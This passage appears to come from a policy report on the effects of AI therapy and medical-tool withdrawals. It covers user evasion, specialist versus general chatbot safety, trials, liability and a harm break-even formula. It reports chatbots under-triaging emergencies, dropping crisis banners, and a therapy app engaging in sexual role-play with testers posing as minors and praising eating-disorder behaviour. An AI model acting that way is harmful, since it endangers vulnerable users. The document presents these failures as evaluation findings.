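Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They subtracted the change in places unaffected by the withdrawal from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after the withdrawal and then recovered.

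To see how people adapted, the same economists compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that matched Italy's earlier figures. After the block, Google searches about VPNs (virtual private networks), which make a user appear to be in another place, rose relative to this mix. More Italians also began to use bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, and that increase was visible on the first working day.

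The fall in output is much less certain than the rise in evasion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky covering over 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), by another team, estimated an 8.7 percent fall in productivity during the first week. It left out later weeks because Italians who got round the block would make the effect look smaller. All three papers found signs of increased evasion, but none could show how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT, because someone who searches for a VPN may not install one.

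The Italian case suggests that a study of AI withdrawals needs daily or weekly data, since people can change their habits within a working day. The amount of evasion in Italy probably doesn't predict how much would follow other withdrawals. Italians had lost the leading general chatbot and had a strong reason to get it back, while a former Ash user can open ChatGPT legally and has less need for a VPN. The Italian data are also about writing code, and working more slowly for two days is a different loss from going without support during a panic attack.

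### Age checks on adult websites

American age-verification laws resemble AI therapy bans more closely, because the company that obeyed the law left while its rivals stayed. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked adults as well as minors in nearly all of those states. XVideos and XNXX, its two biggest competitors, ignored the laws and kept operating.

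Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a rotating panel of about 550,000 American desktop and mobile users between 2022 and 2024. For each state Pornhub withdrew from, they compared time spent on adult sites with time spent in states where Pornhub was still available, from 16 weeks before the withdrawal to eight weeks after. The records tie each device to its owner's location, so visits are counted in the right state even if the person uses a VPN.

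| What happened to the time people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites | Out of every 100 hours | Share of the time on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law | 50 | – |
| It continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 30 | 59% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21% |
| It stopped | 10 | 21% |

The last column is the one to compare with a product withdrawal because it covers only time on the sites that people could no longer reach normally (it adds up to 101 because of rounding). People moved about a fifth of that time to a competitor and gave up about another fifth. The economists found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. People who switched went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX. If displaced AI users behave similarly, most of them will go to ChatGPT or another well-known product, and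 a regulator should examine those first.

Earlier estimates from search data are rougher. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) applied the synthetic method to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to all searches. A later version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reported that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for its largest non-complying rival had risen by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent.

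In the browsing records, time on the large non-complying sites rose by only about 21 percent (0.49 minutes a week per device, from 2.29). That doesn't support concluding from the search figures that about half of Pornhub's audience had gone to the rival. Searches can exaggerate a move because newcomers look up a site's name and regular visitors often don't need to. They can also miss VPN users, whom Google may place in another state. An assessor with only Google Trends can use it to see whether interest in ChatGPT rises after an app leaves, but not to estimate how many people moved.

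The browsing study also has gaps. It can't capture private browsing windows, 87 percent of its devices were desktop computers, and it has no data on minors, whom the laws were meant to protect.

The largest group in the study, the people who probably used a VPN, may have no equivalent after many AI withdrawals. A VPN can restore access to a website that blocks by location. It is less useful for an app that has gone from the local app store or checks a user's account, and useless for one that has closed everywhere, as Woebot did. If those users could not get around a withdrawal, and either switched to rivals or stopped in the same proportions as everyone else, about half of the lost time would move to rivals and half would end. The British survey found a similar split, 27 percent and 26 percent, but this is probably a coincidence, since the study measures hours and the survey counts people,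 nearly half of whom named neither.

AI users may also be more likely to switch because ChatGPT is lawful, respectable and already on many people's phones, while the rival adult sites were openly ignoring the law. But a general chatbot may be a worse substitute for a therapy app than one video site is for another. Supporters of age checks would count every hour less spent on adult sites as a success, whereas a lonely person who stops talking to a therapy app and talks to nobody has not clearly benefited.

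### Doctors without an approved tool

No study appears to have followed the British and European doctors who lost access to OpenEvidence in April 2026. Some doctors were already using general chatbots before that withdrawal. In February 2024 Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British GPs and found that a fifth had used generative AI in their clinical practice, most often ChatGPT. More than a quarter of those users had asked for possible diagnoses.

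The GPs turned to ChatGPT when few approved alternatives existed, which fits the idea that professionals without an approved tool use whatever is available. But the survey didn't establish that the lack of alternatives was the cause. ChatGPT is free and good at drafting letters, and many of the same doctors might have used it even if they'd had an approved tool. Some of OpenEvidence's users may also have switched to a certified competitor or gone back to textbooks.

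Hospitals could find out fairly cheaply whether doctors switched from OpenEvidence to general chatbots, because many keep records of the websites staff visit on their networks. They could compare weekly chatbot visits before and after April 2026 in departments that had used OpenEvidence heavily and departments that hadn't. The records would miss doctors who use their own phones, and there could be many of them. Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, and a hospital with strict software rules may similarly lead doctors to use chatbots on personal devices instead.

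### A study of the next state ban

A state that bans AI therapy could learn more than all of this research if it planned the study before the law took effect. The calculation is the same difference-in-differences that the economists used:

*effect of the ban = change among users in the ban state − change among users in similar states*

In an invented example, one state bans an app that stays available in comparison states. Before the ban, 40 percent of the app's users in both groups of states also turn to a general chatbot for support each week. Six months after the ban, 58 percent do so in the ban state and 50 percent in the comparison states, so the ban raised chatbot use by 8 percentage points. A survey of the ban state alone would show a rise of 18 points, because it would include users who would have started using chatbots anyway.

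Buying browsing data would not be enough to show where users go, because therapy apps have too few users. Ash had about 1,500 users in Illinois, according to one user, in a state of nearly 13 million people. A panel of 550,000 Americans would include roughly 20,000 people from Illinois, of whom two or three would have used Ash. The records also can't show whether someone opened ChatGPT to talk about a divorce or to work on a spreadsheet, whereas the purpose of a visit to Pornhub is usually clear.

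The researchers would therefore need to start from the app's own users:

1. Before the firm announces its exit, it invites a random sample of recent users in the ban state and in several similar states. An independent team runs the study and holds the answers.
2. The team records everything each person uses for support, including general chatbots, therapists and friends, and how many hours they spend on each.
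3. It repeats the questions after two weeks, three months and six months. The Italian programmers adapted within days, while a place with a therapist can take months.
4. Some participants agree to share their phones' records of time spent in each app, and label a sample of their chatbot conversations by topic. This checks what people remember against what they did.
5. The team publishes its method before it sees any results, and its funding with them.

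To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, such as between 40 and 50 percent, the study needs about 385 people in each group at the end. If half drop out, it has to recruit about 770 per group. For Ash in Illinois, that would have meant recruiting half of its users there, so a small state may have to pool several apps or work with other states that pass similar laws.

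The likely biases point in different directions. People who loved the app will be keener to take part, which would exaggerate the loss. The firm can help correct for this by supplying anonymous figures on how much the people who declined had used the app. A farewell message that blames lawmakers, like the one Ash showed in Illinois, could make users' answers angrier. In the other direction, some people may hide their use of ChatGPT because they wrongly believe the ban applies to them.

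A single state is also a weak test, because something else might happen there in the same months, such as a new crisis line or a local news story about a chatbot and a suicide. Studying several states whose bans started on different dates would make a coincidence less likely. The team can also repeat the calculation as if each comparison state had passed a ban. If this often shows effects as large as the one found for the real ban, the result could be chance.

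A list of existing users also leaves out everyone who would have joined later, and over a few years they may outnumber the people on it. Illinois offered a good way to study them, because Ash turned away people who tried to set up a profile there while accepting them in neighbouring Wisconsin. Both groups sought the same app in the same weeks and differed mainly in which state they lived in. Researchers could have put a short invitation on the refusal screen and another on the Wisconsin welcome screen, then asked both groups a month later whom or what they were talking to.

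## Comparing the safety of the tools that leave and the tools that stay

Critics of strict rules usually assume that users who lose a tool end up with a worse one. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) makes the usual argument for specialist tools, that a chatbot built only for psychological support differs in important ways from a general one, but it calls the evidence that mental health chatbots work "still thin".

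An assessor who calls one tool safer than another should distinguish how often each tool harms people from who is accountable when it does. Certification doesn't guarantee good advice, and a firm can make a careful product even if it has no legal duties.

### Medical search tools and general chatbots

OpenEvidence has more published test results than any other withdrawn tool. In a study that Nature Medicine published on 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, both tools for doctors, with three general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on two standard 500-question tests.

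| Tool | MedQA (medical exam questions) | HealthBench (agreement with expert clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

These tests may have favoured the general models. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports a warning from the journal's reviewers that these models had probably seen the questions and answers in training. A panel of AI models also did the grading. The team therefore added 100 questions that doctors had actually asked an AI. Twelve doctors rated the answers, three to each answer, for correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm, without knowing which tool had written them. The general models again did best, and the two specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

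OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system for a competing product, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had followed the rules on disclosing interests. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who wasn't involved in the study, gave a better reason for caution. She said general models write more fluently, and doctors may reward that in an overall rating.

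*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) soon found the opposite. In the study, 149 American doctors compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions that other doctors had typed into OpenEvidence that June. Each pair set OpenEvidence's answer against one from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answer in roughly 41 percent of comparisons and the general model's in roughly 16 percent, and rated the rest about equal. They also preferred OpenEvidence more often on clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

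None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2 percent completed the survey. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the others.

The studies may disagree largely because their questions came from different tools. The NYU team took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool did better on the questions doctors had chosen to ask it. The OpenEvidence questions are the better sample for judging a withdrawal, because doctors who lost OpenEvidence will now put those questions to ChatGPT. The specialised tool did better on them, though the evidence comes from a survey conducted by its maker.

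A doctor can also prefer one of two safe answers. First, Do NOHARM, a Stanford and Harvard study, counted dangerous advice directly, using 100 real cases that family doctors had asked specialists about. PPC Land (2026) reported that the specialised tool AMBOSS LiSA made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases, compared with 11.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.5 for GPT-5. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, made 40.1. A baseline that recommended no action in any case made 29.

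In that test, the choice of general model mattered far more than whether the tool was specialised. A doctor who moves from a specialised tool to a leading general model may lose little, but if these cases are typical, one who moves to a weak model could do worse than with no advice.

### Recognising an emergency

ChatGPT Health became the standard example of an unsafe health chatbot in February 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that it under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. They created 960 prompts from 30 medical scenarios by including or omitting test results and varying details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the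 emergency department now.

The 51.6 percent comes from 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health told a patient having an asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses. It gave the same advice in 5 of 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such error in 128 responses. The error rate across all six conditions is 17 percent. The asthma result is alarming, but these results don't support the general claim that the product misses half of emergencies.

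In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence the same 960 prompts. It under-triaged 8 of the 64 emergencies (12.5 percent), all when the prompt left out test results. It was no better than ChatGPT Health at recognising minor problems. OpenEvidence recommended too much care in 68 percent of the cases that patients could have managed at home, compared with 64.8 percent for ChatGPT Health.

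OpenEvidence's 12.5 percent and ChatGPT Health's 51.6 percent both come from tools built for health questions, so the gap doesn't show that such tools are safer than ordinary chatbots. OpenAI also held ChatGPT Health back from Europe, where OpenEvidence withdrew, so a doctor in Leeds who lost OpenEvidence would more likely have opened an ordinary chatbot. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic versions of the same emergency prompts. Eight of the 48 responses, or 16.7 percent, under-triaged the case, which is close to OpenEvidence's rate. All eight errors involved asthma without test results.

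The required answer format can greatly change these rates. When the six models replied to the same emergencies in their own words, the under-triage rate rose to 50 percent. But every response counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the scoring scale treated as waiting 24 to 48 hours. Free-form answers can also reduce under-triage. On a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Regulators should check how a tool had to answer before quoting its triage rate.

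For people who have lost a therapy app, psychiatric emergencies matter more than asthma, and ChatGPT Health handled these badly too. Ramaswamy and colleagues described to it a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results.

General chatbots did better when their task was to judge urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5 percent, and recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in each of those cases. About 97 percent of all their errors were on the side of caution. But each message was about 560 words long and contained every relevant fact, and people don't usually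 write that way during a crisis. The study didn't include Ash, Wysa or any other therapy app, so it can't show whether those would have missed more emergencies.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Most trials of purpose-built therapy bots compare them with minimal alternatives. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, reports that in Woebot's first trial, students who used the bot for two weeks had lower depression scores than students who only received information. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

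Therabot, the chatbot from Nicholas Jacobson's lab, has stronger results. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among the Therabot users with depression. Some of that fall would have happened without the bot, since people often join a trial when they feel at their worst.

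Therabot's users also had protection that an app store doesn't provide. Staff stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and corrected the bot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice, according to a vendor's blog post, *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) notes the researchers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without a clinician's oversight. The trial is good evidence for a supervised therapy bot, but weaker evidence for an app that people use alone.

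The published evidence for Ash includes *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot with 305 adults. Two of its four authors worked for Slingshot AI. The pilot had no control group, so it can't separate the app's effect from ordinary recovery.

A regulator needs a trial that compares a therapy bot with ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran one with 147 adults in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, an app that leads users through structured therapy sessions, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without a chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on the other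 depression scale, anxiety or wellbeing, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

That trial does not prove that the two are equally good, because its groups of 44 and 60 were probably too small to detect a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. The participants used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o between late 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment.

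The trial is even less informative about harm. The researchers reported no safety incidents among the 104 people assigned a chatbot. When a trial finds no incidents, a standard rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of people, which here gives about 3 percent. A tool that seriously harmed one user in 50 could easily have caused no incidents in this trial, yet at that rate it would harm 20,000 of a million users. Trials designed to measure improvement are usually too small to detect rare but serious harms, whichever kind of tool they test.

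### Apps for teenagers

There is little evidence that mental health apps are safer for teenagers than general chatbots. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers' mental health support in November 2025, then gave Wysa's consumer app the same rating in 2026. Testers posing as children held more than 3,100 exchanges with five mental health products, and psychiatrists from Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Wysa played adult sexual games with testers posing as 13-year-olds and praised behaviour typical of eating disorders. A teenager could leave its suicide pathway by denying the problem once.

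Two products that schools provide did much better. Alongside received a low risk rating and Sonar a minimal one. Sonar's AI only suggests replies, and a trained person sends every message. Alongside's chatbot talks to the pupil directly but alerts school staff when a conversation becomes risky. When testers simulated a crisis on either product, somebody phoned the child's guardian within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media attributes these results to people and procedures rather than better models. Alongside's software once labelled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so the pupil's safety depends heavily on the person reading the alert.

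The ratings come from staged conversations, so they don't measure what happened to real teenagers. They also apply less well to adults, the intended market for apps such as Ash. Still, they suggest that it is more useful to ask whether a person finds out when a user is in danger than whether a tool is purpose-built. A ban that removes an unsupervised app but leaves ChatGPT may change little for a 15-year-old, while one that also removed Sonar would take away a better tool than either.

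### Why exam scores don't settle safety in use

The models in the NYU study scored between 88 and 97 percent on exam questions. An exam question contains the relevant facts and no others, and the person marking it knows the answer, but a patient using a model has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much of LLMs' accuracy is lost when the public uses them for medical help. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to handle as they would at home. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

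| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group were significantly better at naming a condition than those who used a chatbot, and about equally good at choosing a level of care. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

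Exam scores did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of people using them got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients, a cheap way to test a chatbot, also produced better results than real participants did. Helen Salisbury, a GP, objected in *AI medical chatbots* (2026) to the researchers' question about "why humans fail" with these tools. Working out which details matter is the doctor's job in a consultation, so a chatbot that leaves it to the patient lacks part of a doctor's skill.

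A purpose-built tool could have an advantage here, because its designers can make it ask for the missing details. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested this in a study offered to 5,960 American adults who used the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent built to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more complete and better suited to the patient. Safety was similarly high in all three groups, though preparing for an appointment is a fairly low-risk task.

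### How current the results are

The models in the Bean study were old by the time it appeared in February 2026, and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of people. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most recent tests, run in July 2026. Among 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. The test excluded clinical tools, and all three companies have updated their models since.

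A newer model isn't always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues could compare an older and a newer version in four model families. The newer version recognised more psychiatric emergencies in two families, the same number in one and fewer in another.

Newer general models may also improve the specialised tools, since many of these contain a general model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a product for patients that wraps clinical components around general language models. It cites an evaluation where comparable systems were only modestly more accurate than the plain models but processed more than ten times as much text. If that pattern is common, the performance gap between the tools that leave and the tools that stay will often be small and will change with each release. A rule that assumes one kind of tool is safer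 would need retesting every few months.

### Who answers for harm

Accountability changes more slowly than a tool's performance and doesn't depend on it. The table lists the main duties in the US and the EU for three kinds of product.

| Duty | Certified medical device | Wellness app outside device law | General-purpose tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Maker must show safety and performance, often to an outside body | No clinical test | No clinical test; in the EU, developers of the largest models must assess systemic risks |
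| Incident reporting | Maker must report deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days in the US and 15 in the EU | None under device law | None under device law; in the EU, developers of the largest models must report serious incidents |
| Recall | Regulators can order one | No device recall; consumer agencies can act against false claims | No device recall; the European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market |
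| Professional duty | None for the software; a doctor who uses it remains responsible for the patient | None | None for the software; a doctor who uses it remains responsible for the patient |
| Liability | Users can sue, but US approval by the strictest route blocks many claims | Users can sue, but a small firm may be unable to pay | Users can sue, and the firm can usually pay |

Certification makes the biggest difference to testing and incident reporting. When a certified device injures people, its maker has to tell the regulator, which can look for patterns across reports. No such system was in place to reveal ChatGPT Health's erratic crisis banner, which outside researchers found because they chose to look. Certification doesn't always require a clinical trial, however. In the US, many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is similar to one already on sale.

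Doctors are responsible for their patients' care whichever AI tool they use. A British GP who asks ChatGPT about a drug dose is as responsible for the prescription as one who asks OpenEvidence, so OpenEvidence's withdrawal left the main safeguard in place. When a person talks to a therapy app alone, no professional has that responsibility. Common Sense Media points out that a therapist who harms a patient can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence, while an app's maker faces neither risk. Sonar and Alongside partly fill this gap by involving school staff.

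Certification can reduce a developer's liability. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device bars many claims under state law. The owner of an uncertified app may be easier to sue in theory, but a firm as small as Yara could not have paid a large award, while OpenAI or Google could. Lawsuits against chatbot makers will show how willing courts are to hold them responsible. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including both wellness apps and general chatbots, and covers medically recognised psychological harm.

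Slides from the Society for Digital Mental Health contrast purpose-built tools, whose makers invest in clinical validation, with general-purpose models, which nobody has to validate clinically. Some careful firms do make that investment, but where validation is voluntary, a firm can stop whenever money runs short.

None of the six withdrawn health and therapy products appears to have held a device certificate in the market it left, so their users had the protections in the table's middle column. Users who move to ChatGPT lose almost no legal accountability, and in Europe they may gain a little. Critics who say that a withdrawal pushes people from accountable tools to unaccountable ones usually have in mind a certified therapy bot, which nobody has yet put on sale in the United States. A rule would cause a real loss of accountability if it drove out a certified tool such as DR.INFO or stopped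 a careful firm from seeking certification.

### Choosing the right comparison

An assessor has to compare the tool a particular group lost with what the group is likely to use next. The evidence covers some of these switches much better than others.

| Who moves, and from what | Closest evidence | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors looking up treatments with OpenEvidence | Feng and colleagues; the NYU study | Divided, leaning towards OpenEvidence on its own users' questions |
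| People asking how urgent a symptom is | Jia and colleagues; Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Little between OpenEvidence and ordinary general models; both ahead of ChatGPT Health |
| Adults with mild depression using a therapy app | Kuta and colleagues | Neither, though the trial could have missed a moderate difference |
| Teenagers using a consumer app | Common Sense Media | Neither; tools with human staff are safer than both |
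| Adults in a suicidal crisis using a therapy app | No direct comparison | Unknown |

The last row matters most for safety, and a regulator could fill it in. Before an app leaves, its maker could supply a sample of conversations in which users showed signs of danger, with identifying details removed. Researchers could send the same messages to the general chatbots those users are likely to try, and clinicians could rate all the replies without knowing which tool wrote them. The test would need about 430 conversations per tool to distinguish a 5 percent rate of dangerous replies from a 10 percent rate. It would not show what happens when a frightened person misreads a reply or stops typing, so researchers would also need to run a trial with real people for the less dangerous situations.

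## Calculating whether a rule makes people safer overall

A rule can improve every product that stays on the market and still do net harm, if enough people end up with something worse. Four quantities decide it, and an assessor with rough estimates of them can work out the answer on paper:

- *b* is the harm rate among users of the covered products before the rule.
- *c* is the harm rate among users of the products that comply and stay.
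- *a* is the average harm rate among displaced users, whatever they turn to, including no help at all.
- *d* is the share of users displaced.

The change in harm per user is

*(1 − d)(c − b) + d(a − b)*

The first part covers people whose product stays, and the second covers people who lose theirs. A negative total means that the rule makes people safer. Setting the total to zero gives the break-even displacement, the share of users displaced at which the added harm among them cancels the rule's safety gains:

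*break-even displacement = (b − c) / (a − c)*

This applies only if *a* is higher than *b*. If the alternatives are no more dangerous than the old products, a rule that improves the remaining products can't do net harm, however many people it displaces.

### One rule with three kinds of substitute

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users of therapy apps come to serious harm each year, and that a new rule cuts this to 4 in every 10,000 for the apps that comply. (All these numbers are invented.) The table shows how many of the original 10,000 users would come to serious harm under the rule.

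| Share of users displaced | Alternatives harm 8 per 10,000 | Alternatives harm 14 per 10,000 | Alternatives harm 34 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 7 | 13 |
| 100% | 8 | 14 | 34 |
| Break-even displacement | None | 60% | 20% |

If 30 percent of 10,000 users leave for alternatives, the same rule prevents three cases of harm overall when those alternatives harm 14 in every 10,000 users, but adds three cases when they harm 34 in every 10,000.

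If every covered product leaves, *c* drops out of the calculation because nobody is using a compliant product. The rule then helps only if the alternatives are safer than the products that left, which can easily happen. For example, a state might drive out bots that have invented licence numbers and a harm rate of 40, and all their users might move to a chatbot with a rate of 14.

The result therefore depends heavily on which users are counted. Nearly all of Ash's users in Illinois were displaced, but the share was lower among users of all therapy apps in the state because Earkick stayed open. A critic who counts only Ash's users omits everyone the law might have protected on other apps. An official can make the opposite error by counting only the apps that stayed, which omits everyone who lost one.

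An assessor may know how many people a rule displaced but have little idea how dangerous their alternatives are. The assessor can then use the formula to calculate how dangerous those alternatives would have to be to cancel out the rule's safety benefit. In this example, with 30 percent displaced, the alternatives would have to harm 24 people per 10,000, more than twice the old rate. Clinicians who couldn't estimate ChatGPT's harm rate might still be willing to say whether it is twice as dangerous as a typical therapy app.

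Measuring the rates directly would be very hard, because a study would need about 117,000 users of each tool to have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 10 per 10,000 from a rate of 14. People in severe distress will come to harm more often with any tool, so *a* has to describe what happens to the displaced users rather than to the average ChatGPT user.

### Estimating the alternatives from the British survey

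An assessor can calculate *a* using the shares in *Generic AI or Nothing*, the survey of British users who had lost a wellbeing app. The survey didn't measure harm, so both sets of harm rates below are invented.

| Main source of support | Share | Harm per 10,000, mild assumptions | Harm per 10,000, severe assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | 27% | 12 | 20 |
| No support | 26% | 10 | 25 |
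| Professional care | 13% | 4 | 4 |
| Something else | 34% | 8 | 10 |
| Weighted average (*a*) | | 9.1 | 15.8 |

The app left the whole country, so *d* is 1 for its users. If the app had harmed 10 in 10,000 users, its withdrawal would prevent about one case of harm per 10,000 under the mild assumptions and add nearly six under the severe ones. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, so the survey alone can't show whether the withdrawal made people safer.

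Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. Starting from the mild assumptions, the withdrawal becomes harmful if general-purpose AI harms more than about 15 in 10,000 people, or if going without support harms more than about 14 in 10,000. The people with no support are almost as numerous as those who turned to general-purpose AI and affect the result about as much, though critics of strict rules talk mostly about ChatGPT. The group that turned to something else is the largest of the four and the least understood, and raising its rate of harm from 8 to 11 in 10,000 would also make the withdrawal harmful.

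Many of these people probably used ChatGPT for support before they lost the app, so the starting rate *b* has to include all the harm they suffered in those months, whatever its source. Otherwise the calculation counts harm that was already happening as an effect of the withdrawal.

### Why a lost benefit counts as harm

A regulator might prefer to count only harm that a tool causes, such as a dangerous reply. People with no support would then have a harm rate of zero, because this definition excludes those who get worse on their own. Putting zero in the "no support" row lowers the severe average from 15.8 to 9.3, so a withdrawal that looked harmful now looks safe, even though nothing has changed for the users.

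A better method is to count outcomes, whatever their cause, such as suicide attempts or depression still untreated after six months. If an app would have helped someone recover and its withdrawal leaves them ill, they are worse off in the same way as someone made ill by a bad reply. Losing the tool can also hurt in itself. Kelly and colleagues (2026) warn in JMIR AI that users may be unprepared when an AI support tool stops or gets worse, and that some may grieve.

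However, the withdrawal of an app should count as a large loss only if the app helps its users. If it doesn't, they lose only something they liked. Trials of therapy apps have mostly been small or lacked a useful comparison, and a firm's claim that its app helps people isn't a reason to count a large loss.

Different harms also need a common scale to be added together. A single total can hide the fact that many bad weeks are being weighed against one death. Officials who don't want to decide how many bad weeks equal a death can do the calculation separately for each kind of harm and publish both results.

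### What the formula leaves out

The four quantities describe people who use existing products, but a rule also affects products that nobody has built yet. Some of the products it deters would have been good, but surveys can't identify the people who would have benefited, because those products never had users. Others would have been dangerous, and comparing existing apps before and after the rule misses the harm prevented by deterring them. If many careless therapy bots are about to launch in a state, *b* should be the harm rate those bots would have produced, which may be much higher than today's.

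The rule may also lead developers of general chatbots to improve how their products handle a crisis, because they see therapy apps facing penalties. In the worked example, if this lowers the alternatives' harm rate from 14 to 9, there is no break-even point and the rule is beneficial at any level of displacement. But an assessor should credit the rule only with improvements it caused, since developers had other reasons to improve crisis handling, including lawsuits.

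The formula can still be useful, but an assessor should state a time horizon, because displacement will probably matter most over six months, while the products that firms did or didn't build could easily matter more over ten years.

### Infant seats on aircraft

The closest real example of a break-even calculation concerns babies on planes. Children under two may fly on a parent's lap in the United States, but in the early 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing to require a safety seat for each of them. Parents would probably have had to buy another ticket, so some families would have driven instead, which is usually more dangerous than flying.

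Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, first estimated how many lives the seats would save:

1. Young children boarded planes about 6.5 million times a year. At the average rate of 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, that gives 1.8 deaths a year.
2. About 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, where a seat might make a difference. That leaves 0.54.
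3. They assumed that in such a crash a child in a safety seat has half the average passenger's risk, and that a child without one has two and a half times the risk of a child with one. This gives 0.27 deaths a year with seats and 0.68 without.

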